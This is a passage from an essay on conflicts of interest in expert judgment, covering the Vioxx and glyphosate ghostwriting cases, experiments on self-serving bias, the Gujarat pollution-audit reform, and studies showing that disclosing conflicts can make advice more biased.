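The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and they overlap almost completely, so the omission did not conceal the gap between the drugs. The original article already showed that heart attacks were about four times as common on Vioxx. But all three missing heart attacks were in patients with no medical need for aspirin. Leaving them out supported what the editors called a misleading conclusion, that the risk differed between these patients and the few who should have been taking aspirin for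 heart trouble. From that, a doctor could have inferred that Vioxx was safe for most people.

The article's wording reassured readers more than the missing cases did. It described the difference in heart attacks as a reduction in risk with naproxen, not an increase with Vioxx, and gave percentages without the number of heart attacks. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the trial could not show which drug was responsible, and naproxen does affect blood clotting somewhat as aspirin does. But if Vioxx were harmless, a relative risk of 5 would mean that naproxen had prevented four out of every five heart attacks, far more than aspirin prevents. An author with nothing at stake might well have doubted that.

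Merck replied that the three heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date set in advance and so did not belong in the main analysis. The company had reported them to the US Food and Drug Administration in August 2000, and the agency made them public in February 2001. The journal's editors learned of them then, but until November 2005 they believed the authors had found out too late to include them. In February 2006 the editors reaffirmed their concern, writing that the trial had stopped counting heart problems a month before it stopped counting stomach problems, and that neither they nor the academic authors had known this.

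If the editors were right about the cut-off, the academic authors knew little more about it than the journal's readers did. Eleven of the authors who did not work for Merck defended the article, and they may well have believed what they signed. One of them was Thomas Schnitzer, a rheumatologist at Northwestern University, whom Pharm Exec interviewed about the omission for *Thought leader scientific expression*.

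A second Vioxx trial, Advantage, is a plainer example. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, reports that the published results omitted the deaths of some participants. The first author, an outside doctor named Jeffrey Lisse, later said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, and that its staff had written the first draft and sent it to him for editing. When a reporter asked about one woman's death, he answered, "Basically, I went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me." Merck had chosen the evidence he saw, and nothing here suggests that a fee changed how he read it.

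### The glyphosate review

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate weed killer, by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. They concluded that it posed no health risk to humans under expected conditions of use. In 2017 a lawsuit made public an email in which a Monsanto employee considered how to produce another paper with outside scientists. He suggested that the company could save money by "doing the writing", while the scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

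The journal retracted the review only in late 2025. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes Martin van den Berg, the editor who retracted it, as saying that nobody had raised the matter with him earlier. Two scholars, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, did so in July 2025. Van den Berg objected chiefly that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the article without being named as authors. He also criticised its reliance on the company's unpublished studies when others existed.

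Unlike most ghostwriting cases, this one involved a published acknowledgement. The authors thanked scientists at Monsanto "who made significant contributions to the development of exposure assessments", mentioned "many other discussions", and named key personnel who had given scientific support. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains this was an appropriate description. In Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026), the interviewer asked Borgert, a pharmacologist who has consulted for Monsanto, whether a typical reader would take those words to mean company staff might have written large parts of the paper. He said he would expect the company to have supplied written summaries of the studies, and that nothing in the acknowledgement ruled this out.

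An experienced toxicologist may read it that way. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, point out that the European Food Safety Authority found the declaration clear to its own reviewers. Other readers seem to have missed the point. According to Kaurov, in the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, people long treated the review as independent and authoritative. So the declaration may have been informative to specialists who knew how industry papers are produced, but to few others.

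Borgert and his 65 co-signatories want the retraction reversed. They argue that the editor identified no scientific error, that the authors had no access to the omitted studies because rival companies owned them, and that New York Medical College, where Williams worked, had investigated and found no evidence of ghostwriting. They add that later assessments with fuller data reached the same conclusion. This last argument is their best, because ghostwriting does not make a conclusion false. Several regulators still consider glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer, though the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic in 2015. The US Environmental Protection Agency told The New Lede that its next assessment will not rely on the retracted article (*Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025).

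However, one of the later papers that Borgert and his colleagues cite in support is a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim, who is also a signatory. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that the review's publisher is now investigating it. Greim's co-author Christian Strupp stands by the review, and Bayer notes that it openly named a Monsanto employee as an author. The editorial's disclosure lists ten signatories with relevant ties in the past five years and the other 56, including Greim, as having nothing to disclose. That may be accurate under a five-year rule, but a reader would still want to know that one of the signatories had written some of the cited evidence.

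### Who opens the files, and who reads them

Records like these can show when an author knew about a heart attack, but most of them come out through lawsuits, so they are poor evidence of how often such concealment happens. Nobody knows how many other companies would look as bad if a court opened their archives. Concealment by people careful enough to avoid email would not appear in the records.

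The archives are also large enough to support a selective reading. Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* puts the Merck documents at 20 million pages, and the plaintiffs' lawyers naturally looked for the worst of them. Several scholars who interpreted the documents also had a stake. HealthDay's *Vioxx court documents show minimized mortality risk* describes a 2008 study by Joseph Ross and colleagues of about 250 court documents and published articles. They found that Merck employees had written trial manuscripts and then often given first authorship to academics. The Rheumatologist points out that Ross and his colleagues were paid consultants to the plaintiffs' lawyers.

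That article describes a search of the same documents, which confirmed some of the ghostwriting. For one rheumatologist whom the study had implicated, however, the search found only a grant request that somebody else had sent to a different drug company a decade earlier, and that cited one of the doctor's articles. Krumholz and colleagues, who wrote *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* for the *BMJ* in 2007, disclosed that they had taken part in the litigation at the plaintiffs' request. A reply likened their article to a plaintiff lawyer's opening statement. Merck has always denied acting improperly, and it won most of the Vioxx cases that went to trial before it agreed to a $4.85 billion settlement in November 2007, according to Chemistry World's *The name Vioxx has become synonymous with disaster in the pharmaceutical industry*.

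These objections weaken the broad claims about ghostwriting more than they weaken the account of VIGOR, which rests on a dated memo, a diskette and heart attacks that Merck does not dispute. A good rule is to trust the dated document over anyone's summary of it, including one by someone paid by the other side.

### Strategy in the company, sincerity in the scientist

The files contain much better evidence about the companies' intentions than about the scientists' beliefs. Bero, Glantz and Hong found that the tobacco industry paid for research to enhance its credibility and sought out respected scientists. This strategy doesn't require the scientists to be dishonest. It probably works better when they are sincere, because a sincere sceptic is more convincing than a hired liar, is less likely to confess, and has a good reputation that the company can benefit from.

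Suppose that 100 competent epidemiologists study ambiguous early evidence on a product and ten of them honestly conclude that it is harmless. The manufacturer gives those ten grants, data and invitations to speak, and they publish three reviews each while the other 90 publish one. Reassuring reviews now make up 30 of 120, or 25%, instead of 10%, although nobody has changed their mind. All ten could truthfully say that the money never influenced their conclusions. If the company also controls the data, as Merck did in Advantage, the scientists' honesty protects readers even less.

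Some doubt about passive smoking was sincere. In Quillette's *Dogmatism data and public health* (2023), a researcher recalls that his team's early data showed no clear association with lung cancer, and that they drew no conclusion because they had so few cases. Someone with that experience might go on doubting for good reasons, and a tobacco company might also want to fund them.

None of this rules out self-serving bias. A scientist whose grants depend on one company has reason to find its arguments persuasive, and years of such funding could turn a cautious doubt into a firm conviction. But the letters and emails involve people who had already begun working with a company or hoped to, and they don't show what those people would have concluded without the money. Finding that out takes an experiment in which people with no previous opinion see the same evidence and are randomly assigned to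 who pays them.

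## Experiments that vary who pays the expert

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of students the same 27 pages about a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. The pages included witness reports and both parties' testimony. The researchers randomly made one student in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each student predicted how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded the plaintiff, and those who came close earned money or credit towards a grade.

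The students had no earlier opinion about the accident, and nobody had picked them for their views, so any systematic difference between the two sides came from the assignment. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that the plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice the defendants'. A student who exaggerated would have lost the reward for accuracy, so the predictions are good evidence of what the students believed.

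These beliefs affected the negotiations. In one experiment, 49 pairs of business students had 30 minutes to settle, and on paper each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. If a pair did not settle, the judge's award applied. The plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and by $41,800 in the ten that did not.

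In another version, some pairs learned which side they were on only after reading the file. Their predictions were closer together than those of pairs who knew their sides from the start, and they settled more often. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. Someone who knows he is the plaintiff looks for the driver's mistakes as he reads, so he weighs both parties' mistakes less evenly than someone who learns his side afterwards.

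### Learning of the commission before or after judging

A student playing the plaintiff had both a role and a payoff, whereas *Bribing the Self*, by Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, used only a commission. Advisors recommended one of two investments to a client, and their commission depended on which one they recommended. Some learned of the commission before they evaluated the investments, and others only after they had evaluated them privately. The study had more than 2,000 participants, according to RIA Intel's *Advisor ethics can resemble a house of mirrors*.

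All the advisors knew about the commission by the time they made their recommendations, so any advisor willing to knowingly mislead a client could have done so in either group. But the advisors who learned of it earlier were more likely to give biased advice, and their own beliefs and preferences about the investments shifted too.

Suppose an advisor must recommend either a safe investment or a risky one that could return more, and only the risky one pays her a commission. If she knows this from the start, she can concentrate on the possible return, decide that most clients would want the risky investment, and recommend it with a clear conscience. If she learns about the commission only after concluding that the safe investment is better, she has to go against her own opinion to earn it.

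The advisors' bias persisted when they had only a minimal justification for the recommendation that earned them a commission, but it disappeared when the experimenters removed all justifications. Self-serving bias therefore seems to need some ambiguity. Saccardo, quoted by Carnegie Mellon University, suggests giving advisors less room for flexible judgment and delaying information about commissions. Delay would be hard to arrange outside a laboratory, because a broker who has sold the same fund for years knows what it pays before she meets the client.

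International debating competitions randomly assign teams to argue for or against a motion, so they can be used to test whether taking a side also sways people who practise arguing. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, found that debaters' factual beliefs moved towards the side they had drawn, and that they became more confident in it. The shifts were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but they persisted after the teams had exchanged arguments for an hour, and when the researchers offered ten times as much money for accurate answers. The result with higher payments weakens the common objection that people would be more careful if more depended on being right. An earlier version of *Self-Persuasion* (2019) also reported changes in debaters' attitudes and donations, but the abstract of the published article mentions only beliefs and confidence, which are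 the safer findings.

*Persuasion and self-persuasion* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2020) describes an experiment in which people took an intellectual test and then bet on how well they had done. Those who had heard that they could earn money by persuading others became more confident. People whose confidence the experimenters had raised were also more persuasive, both in what they said and in how they came across. This fits the tobacco companies' interest in respected scientists. It also suggests that hired advocates may sincerely believe what they say partly because they were hired to say it.

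### Professionals hired by one side

American companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five short cases in which the accounting rules did not dictate an answer. In one, a company pays $200 million for a football team whose debts exceed its assets by $12 million. The team loses about $5 million a year and will probably never make money, yet the company records the $212 million difference as an asset called goodwill and does not plan to write it down year by year. The auditors had to say whether they would accept this accounting.

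Half of the participants read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor who was considering putting money into the company. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29% of the time and the investor's auditors 21% of the time. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. The company's auditors also gave more favourable figures of their own, but that difference was not statistically significant.

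The gap is modest, but the auditors were on their guard against bias. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all the participants had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. Several worried that its collapse would reflect badly on them. The experiment also left out most of what might influence an auditor in a real audit. The cases were hypothetical, no client could fire them, and they only imagined who had hired them.

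Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists face a similar conflict when they testify about how dangerous an offender is. In real cases, experts hired by opposing sides tend to score the same offender in favor of the side that hired them. But lawyers may choose experts who already lean their way, as a tobacco company could choose scientists who already had doubts.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, removed that possibility. They paid 108 experts to review the same files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The four files came from real past cases, according to Big Think. Each expert scored the offenders with two widely used risk-assessment instruments.

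Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference for any one offender was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would rate that offender as riskier than a randomly chosen defence expert would about 73 times out of 100, compared with 50 if the hiring side made no difference. Other differences were smaller, and the researchers claim only that some of the experts favoured the side they thought had hired them.

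Murrie and his colleagues recorded the experts' scores but not their private beliefs, so an expert could have skewed a score on purpose. They later sent participants the scores so that each could compare theirs with the others'. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts still did not see themselves as biased, though someone who had skewed a score deliberately would be unlikely to admit it. Randy Otto, another forensic psychologist, told the magazine that people in his profession readily agree that bias is a problem but sincerely believe it does not affect them.

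### How much of the effect is money

Murrie's team varied which side the experts thought they were working for, not how much they could earn by favouring it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tried to separate the effects of side and pay in a second experiment. They recruited 112 people in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller negotiating over a company and an agent advising each of them. All four read the same information. The agents advised the buyer or seller openly, then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. Agents earned a $3 bonus if this estimate came within $3 million of $14 million, the value given by eight professors of accounting and finance.

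The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The researchers paid each agent in one of three ways. Some received a flat $9, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some depended on their client to award them up to $10 of future business. The agents on a flat fee were biased too, which suggests that money alone did not cause the bias. The size of the bias did not differ significantly between the schemes.

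Moore and colleagues infer that answering to someone with a clear preference influenced private judgment more than pay did. They suggest that an agent who takes a client's side for money can explain his behaviour by the money and keep his own opinion, while an agent who does it out of loyalty can't, so he changes his opinion to match what he has said.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that money is harmless. It split 56 agents between two sides and three pay schemes, leaving only about nine in each combination, too few to detect anything but a large difference. The payments were also small. An agent who shared in the client's results gained $2 if the price moved $4 million in the client's favour, less than the $3 bonus for accuracy.

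A third experiment paid every agent a flat $9 and varied how well they knew their clients. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged paperwork, and some chatted with them for a few minutes about hobbies and home towns. The sellers' agents again gave higher private estimates than the buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients favoured them by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the other agents, but this difference could have been due to chance.

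Moore and his colleagues acknowledge that the agents may only have wanted to be consistent with their public advice. But the students in the lawsuit were biased too, and they gave their predictions before making any offers. In the lawsuit, the debates and the company valuations, people leaned towards their own side even though researchers rewarded accurate answers. The bias therefore affected what people believed as well as what they told others. A flat fee, which is a common way to keep experts neutral, didn't remove it.

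### Warning people, and asking them to argue against themselves

Babcock and her colleagues told negotiators about the bias, but this changed neither its size nor how often pairs settled. The negotiators expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

Moore's agents were more candid and acknowledged, when asked, that their role had probably influenced their private estimates, but they greatly underestimated how much. The sellers' agents thought it had raised theirs by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. That adds up to about $1 million, but the actual gap between the two groups' estimates was $7.8 million. The agents also overestimated their accuracy. In the third experiment, 57% bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of the estimates were.

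An expert who tried to correct for her own bias would therefore probably correct too little. The result is also discouraging for disclosure. These agents could not correctly estimate their own bias even though they knew exactly their role and pay, so a recipient is unlikely to estimate an advisor's bias correctly.

Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. In the experiment with 49 pairs, Babcock and her colleagues asked the students in 23 pairs to do this before they made their predictions. On average, the plaintiffs in these pairs predicted an award $4,676 higher than the defendants did, compared with $21,783 higher in the 26 pairs who made no list.

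| | No list (26 pairs) | List of weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 9 | 1 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The instructions for the list may have contributed to this improvement, because they also told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and defendants that judges often award more than defendants expect. This hinted to each side which way to move its prediction. A plain warning failed, which suggests that the list mattered more, but the researchers tested the warning in a separate experiment.

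Babcock and her colleagues doubt that professionals learn to correct the bias from experience. A lawyer would have to lose at trial repeatedly to notice a pattern, and could blame each loss on an unfair judge. Listing weaknesses takes little effort, so a professional with a stake could do it before every important judgment. Enforcing this would be harder, since outsiders can't tell whether she has made a serious attempt. The students had also held their positions for less than an hour. Someone who has defended a position for years may be better at explaining its weaknesses away.

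### Taking the choice of auditor away from the factory

A regulator can change who hires the expert instead of trying to correct her. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

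To measure how accurate the normal system was, the researchers sent staff from independent engineering colleges to take the same readings at the same places. For airborne particles, the auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit. They put 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit, where a reading would look legal but not suspiciously low. The college staff found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that range.

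Across all pollutants, the auditors were 29 percentage points more likely than the engineers to report a legal reading. The auditors had probably skipped many of the samples altogether. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000.

The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
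2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, which was enough to cover the work.
3. The engineers rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without telling them which ones.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

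The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants covered by the reform than at plants that still chose their own auditors. So the reform did not work by attracting more honest firms.

Plants covered by the reform also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

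### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and her colleagues had too few plants to test each part of the reform separately, so they introduced it as a package. Auditors covered by the reform reported higher pollution from the start of the first year, before accuracy affected their pay, so some combination of random assignment, central payment and rechecking already made a difference. When pay for accuracy began at the start of the second year, the pollution they reported jumped by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This is fairly strong evidence that pay for accuracy helped, although the researchers did not randomise its timing and had to assume that nothing else changed at the reformed plants at the same time.

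There is weaker evidence that rechecking had an effect of its own. Late in the second year, the engineers made unannounced visits to some plants that still chose their own auditors. Auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked on one of these visits reported more accurately at such plants afterwards, presumably because they now thought they might be caught. Higher pay alone does not explain the improvement at the reformed plants. It would have given an audit firm more money to spend on all its audits, but the firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly at the reformed plants.

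Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors gain from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks their readings. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor paid independently can still take money from the factory. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling has a reason to skip it, whoever assigned him. So the experiment supports separating the payer from the assessor only as part of a package.

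It also dealt mainly with deliberate false reporting. An auditor who invents a reading knows it, and can start telling the truth once that pays better. Rewards for accuracy helped the debaters and students much less, who already thought they were accurate. Separation might still help people like them. Moore's agents favoured whoever they worked for, even on a flat fee, so an assessor who works for someone with no preferred answer has less reason to favour one. The auditors who imagined working for an investor, who would want the truth, approved fewer doubtful accounts than those who imagined working for the company.

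Paying for accuracy also requires a way to check the answer. In Gujarat, an engineer could take a second sample from the same outlet within a couple of weeks. No such check is possible for a forecast of a drug's sales in ten years or an auditor's view of whether an AI company's future systems will be dangerous.

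## Disclosure experiments: what advisors do after they disclose

Gujarat's reform required a central fund, a team of engineers and a regulator willing to overrule the factories. Disclosure is much cheaper. In an experiment on jars of coins published in 2005, Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that it made advisors less careful, although in theory it should make them more careful.

### Six jars of coins

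The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and randomly made each one an advisor or a recipient. In each of six rounds, the recipients guessed the value of a jar of coins. A guess within 50 cents of the true value earned $5, and the reward shrank as guesses got worse, reaching zero for those off by more than $5. The jars held between $10.01 and $27.06, with an average of $18.16.

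Recipients saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisors could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Each advisor wrote a suggested value on a form. The experimenter then shuffled the forms and gave one to each recipient. Everyone used a code instead of a name, and a recipient could get a different advisor every round, so advisors had little reputation to protect.

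The advisors earned money in one of three ways:

- With aligned pay, they earned more when the recipient's guess was more accurate, and a note on the form said so.
- With a hidden conflict, they earned more the further the recipient's guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. The form did not mention this.
- With a disclosed conflict, they had the same incentive to push the guess up, but a note in large bold type under their suggestion told the recipient about it.

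Advisors also wrote down their own best estimate of each jar, and earned up to $2 if it was accurate.

| Average per jar | Aligned pay | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's own estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Recipient's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Recipient's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advisor's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

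The hidden conflict raised the average suggestion by $3.68, and disclosing it raised the average by another $4. Advisors with a hidden conflict suggested $3.32 more than they thought the jar was worth, while those with a disclosed conflict suggested $7.10 more. About 70% of the advisors with a disclosed conflict exaggerated more than the average advisor with a hidden one, so a few extreme students did not cause the difference. The analysis also left out the two most extreme suggestions, one cent and $4,000, which came from the same person.

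When the form included a warning, recipients earned about a fifth less and advisors about a quarter more than when it didn't. Both differences fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about 5% of the time for recipients and 7% of the time for advisors.

The hidden conflict cost recipients only five cents a round. The students tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice often pushed recipients towards the truth. Recipients who read the disclosure guessed $18.14 on average, just two cents below the true average, but they earned the least because their individual guesses were further out, by $6.69 on average, compared with $5.14 when the conflict was hidden. To remove the effect of the underestimating, the researchers recalculated everyone's earnings as if each jar held what the advisors with aligned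 pay thought it held. Recipients would then have earned $2.42 with aligned pay, $1.89 with a hidden conflict and $1.42 with a disclosed one, and the loss from disclosure becomes statistically significant.

Advisors with a conflict privately valued the jars at over a dollar more than advisors with aligned pay. This might be the same self-serving bias that affected the students in Babcock's lawsuit experiment, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Even if the difference was real, it accounts for only $1.33 of the $7.68 gap between the suggestions of advisors with aligned pay and those of advisors with a disclosed conflict, so most of the exaggeration was deliberate.

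### Houses and dots

In the coin experiment, the underestimating made the results harder to interpret, and the advisors and recipients had no lasting relationship. The same researchers addressed both weaknesses in a study of house prices, published as part of Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. The version in Cain's dissertation had 261 participants, who estimated the sale prices of four houses near the university. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and $200,384. Recipients had a photograph, a map and a description of each house, while advisors also knew its tax valuation and what similar houses had sold for. Each recipient kept the same advisor for all four houses, and advisors with a disclosed conflict had to write out the disclosure by hand.

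Advisors with aligned pay suggested house values of about $204,500 on average, compared with about $236,000 for those with a hidden conflict and about $255,000 for those with a disclosed one. Privately, all three groups put the average house at between $200,500 and $204,000, so the conflict greatly raised the values advisors suggested without visibly changing what they believed. Recipients earned $1.37 per house when the conflict was hidden and $0.87, over a third less, when the advisor disclosed it. Before the last two rounds, everyone learned what the previous house had sold for, but this didn't help the recipients. Two rounds may have been too few for them to learn much.

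In *Understanding the (perverse) effects of disclosing conflicts of interest* (2019), Sah repeated the house study with small changes to the recipients' part. Advisors again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose. She found little or no evidence that disclosure changed recipients' guesses, the accuracy of those guesses or how heavily recipients discounted the advice. But when she pooled her data with the original study's, recipients who received a disclosure were financially worse off.

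A third task gave a similar result. In the first experiment in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), 97 advisors saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that 409 were filled in. Each advised a recipient, who could see only nine of the dots, on how many were filled in. The recipient earned $5 for a guess within 10 of the right number. The advisor earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. On average, the advice was 29 dots too high when the conflict was hidden and 92 dots too high when the advisor had to disclose it. Advisors earned $6.09 with disclosure and $3.53 without it. Recipients earned $0.65 with disclosure and $1.37 without it, though chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

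The effect on advisors was large in each of three different tasks. The harm to recipients is less certain, since it was borderline in two of the experiments and Sah saw it clearly only after pooling data. Cain, Loewenstein, Moore and Sah have also all worked with at least one of the others, and most of the contrary findings come from researchers outside that group.

### Why an advisor might exaggerate more

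Cain offers two explanations, which often operate together. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which advisors inflate their advice because they expect warned recipients to discount it. He compares the recipient to someone covering his ears and the advisor to someone who yells louder in response.

Suppose an advisor thinks a jar is worth $16 and wants the recipient to guess $20. While her stake is hidden, she expects him to believe her, so she suggests $20. Once her stake is disclosed, she expects him to take a fifth off whatever she suggests, so she suggests $25. If he takes off only a tenth, he guesses $22.50 and is further from the truth than he would have been without the disclosure. Cain notes that an advisor may overshoot like this because she overestimates how suspicious the recipient will be or wants to leave herself a margin.

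The other explanation is moral licensing, which means feeling freer to act in one's own interest after doing something honest. While her stake was hidden, the advisor stopped at $20 because she would have felt guilty going higher. Now that the recipient has been warned, exaggerating feels fair to her, and she suggests $24 without considering whether he will discount her advice.

Strategy alone doesn't explain the coin experiment well. Advisors with a conflict earned the most when the recipient guessed more than $5 too high, so a purely selfish advisor with a hidden conflict would have suggested at least $5 more than she believed. These advisors held back, adding only $3.32 on average. Disclosure should have made them more cautious if they feared naming an unbelievable figure, but it could have relieved any guilt they felt.

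### The poor record of moral licensing

Psychologists had been studying moral licensing before Cain applied it to disclosure. In a 2001 experiment, people who had chosen a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. Later researchers reported similar results for charity, green shopping, dieting and cheating. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) put the average effect at a modest 0.31 standard deviations and found that published studies tended to show larger effects than unpublished ones. That pattern suggests publication bias, which Oostrom also found among the drug trials. Kuper and Bott examined this possibility in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* and noted that several large replications had found a much smaller effect or none.

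Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues give the most direct evidence in *Moral Licensing*. Most of them were doctoral students in a research methods seminar at the University of California, Berkeley. Don Moore, who had helped run the coin experiment, was one of their teachers and co-authors. From 224 articles, they picked out the experiments they could repeat online and drew a random sample. For each one, they fixed their methods and analysis in advance and recruited two and a half times as many participants as the original study had.

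This gave 25 findings to compare. Moral licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but only 8% of the replications. Another 72% of the replications found no detectable effect, and the remaining 20% found the opposite, with people behaving better after a good deed. Donnelly and her colleagues calculate that if the true effects are as small as the ones they found, the typical original study had about an 11% chance of detecting its effect. They had to leave out experiments that only work in person, and they accept that licensing may exist but be much weaker than the literature suggests.

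Moral licensing may depend on whether other people are watching. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The average effect was 0.65 standard deviations when others could observe the participants and 0.13 when they could not. After correcting for publication bias, they still found moderate evidence of licensing among observed participants. Perhaps people who have shown others that they are good care less about how their next act will look. An advisor's disclosure always has an audience, so some licensing among advisors is possible.

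The general theory never fitted the coin experiment closely, though. The advisors had done nothing virtuous, since the form disclosed their stake whether they liked it or not. Cain describes something more like a change in the rules of the game. Bluffing is acceptable in poker because everyone knows that players do it, and an advisor may think the same about exaggerating to someone who knows her incentives. If so, she doesn't need moral credit from a good deed. The replication failures are therefore a good reason to doubt the moral-credit explanation, but they don't undermine the findings about the advice, which the researchers measured directly.

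### Professional norms and fines

In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019), Sah describes several experiments in which disclosing a conflict tended to increase bias when ordinary participants played financial advisors and reduce it when they played medical advisors. Sah thinks that disclosure reminds advisors how people in their position are supposed to behave, and that most people expect financial advisors to look after themselves and doctors to look after their patients. She also tested real financial and medical advisors, and disclosure typically made their advice less biased.

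The result with professionals is the hardest to reconcile with Cain's prediction. He expected disclosure to do the most harm where ethical norms normally restrain advisors, since unscrupulous advisors already exaggerate as much as they can. Working doctors and financial advisors should be among those restrained by norms, yet their advice became less biased when they disclosed.

Money can also restrain an advisor. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, thought the coin experiment lacked two features of financial advice: an investor can keep his money, and he can punish a bad advisor. They paired 202 students as advisors and recipients. The recipient started with 100 points, worth $10, and could invest as many as he liked. His investment doubled if he guessed within 10 of a hidden number between 1 and 100, and halved otherwise. The advisor knew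 that the number was between 26 and 50, so her honest best guess was 38. She earned 100 points, plus 40% of the number the recipient guessed if he invested anything.

In half of the pairs, the recipient could also commit in advance to fining the advisor. If he then lost money, he paid 10 points, and the advisor lost 25 points if her advice had been more than 10 away from the true number.

| | Average distance of advice from 38 | Recipient's average earnings |
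|---|---|---|
| Hidden conflict, no fines | 20 | 93 points |
| Hidden conflict, fines possible | 20 | 102 points |
| Disclosed conflict, no fines | 15 | 112 points |
| Disclosed conflict, fines possible | 10 | 134 points |

Disclosure didn't make advice worse in this experiment. On its own, it seemed to help a little, but that could have been chance. Disclosure combined with possible fines clearly improved the advice. When there were no fines, 22% of recipients who knew about the conflict invested nothing, while everyone who didn't know about it invested something.

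The effect on advisors is surprising because only 15% of the recipients who knew about the conflict committed themselves to a fine. At that rate, an advisor who gave bad advice lost less than four points to fines on average, but gained eight by persuading the recipient to guess 58 instead of 38. The advisors must have overestimated the danger of a fine, or had reasons beyond the money to dislike one. Church and Kuang point out that their fines were unusually reliable, because a recipient who chose to fine a bad advisor always succeeded. Investors outside the laboratory often can't tell whether bad advice or bad luck lost them their money.

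Two economists ran another financial advice experiment, with about 30 pairs in each condition. The conflict harmed clients, but disclosing it harmed advisors rather than helping them, and the advisors showed no sign of strategic exaggeration or moral licensing. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The materials also included a statement from Australian company law that resembled financial firms' mottos about putting clients first, so the norms Sah studied may have influenced the advisors.

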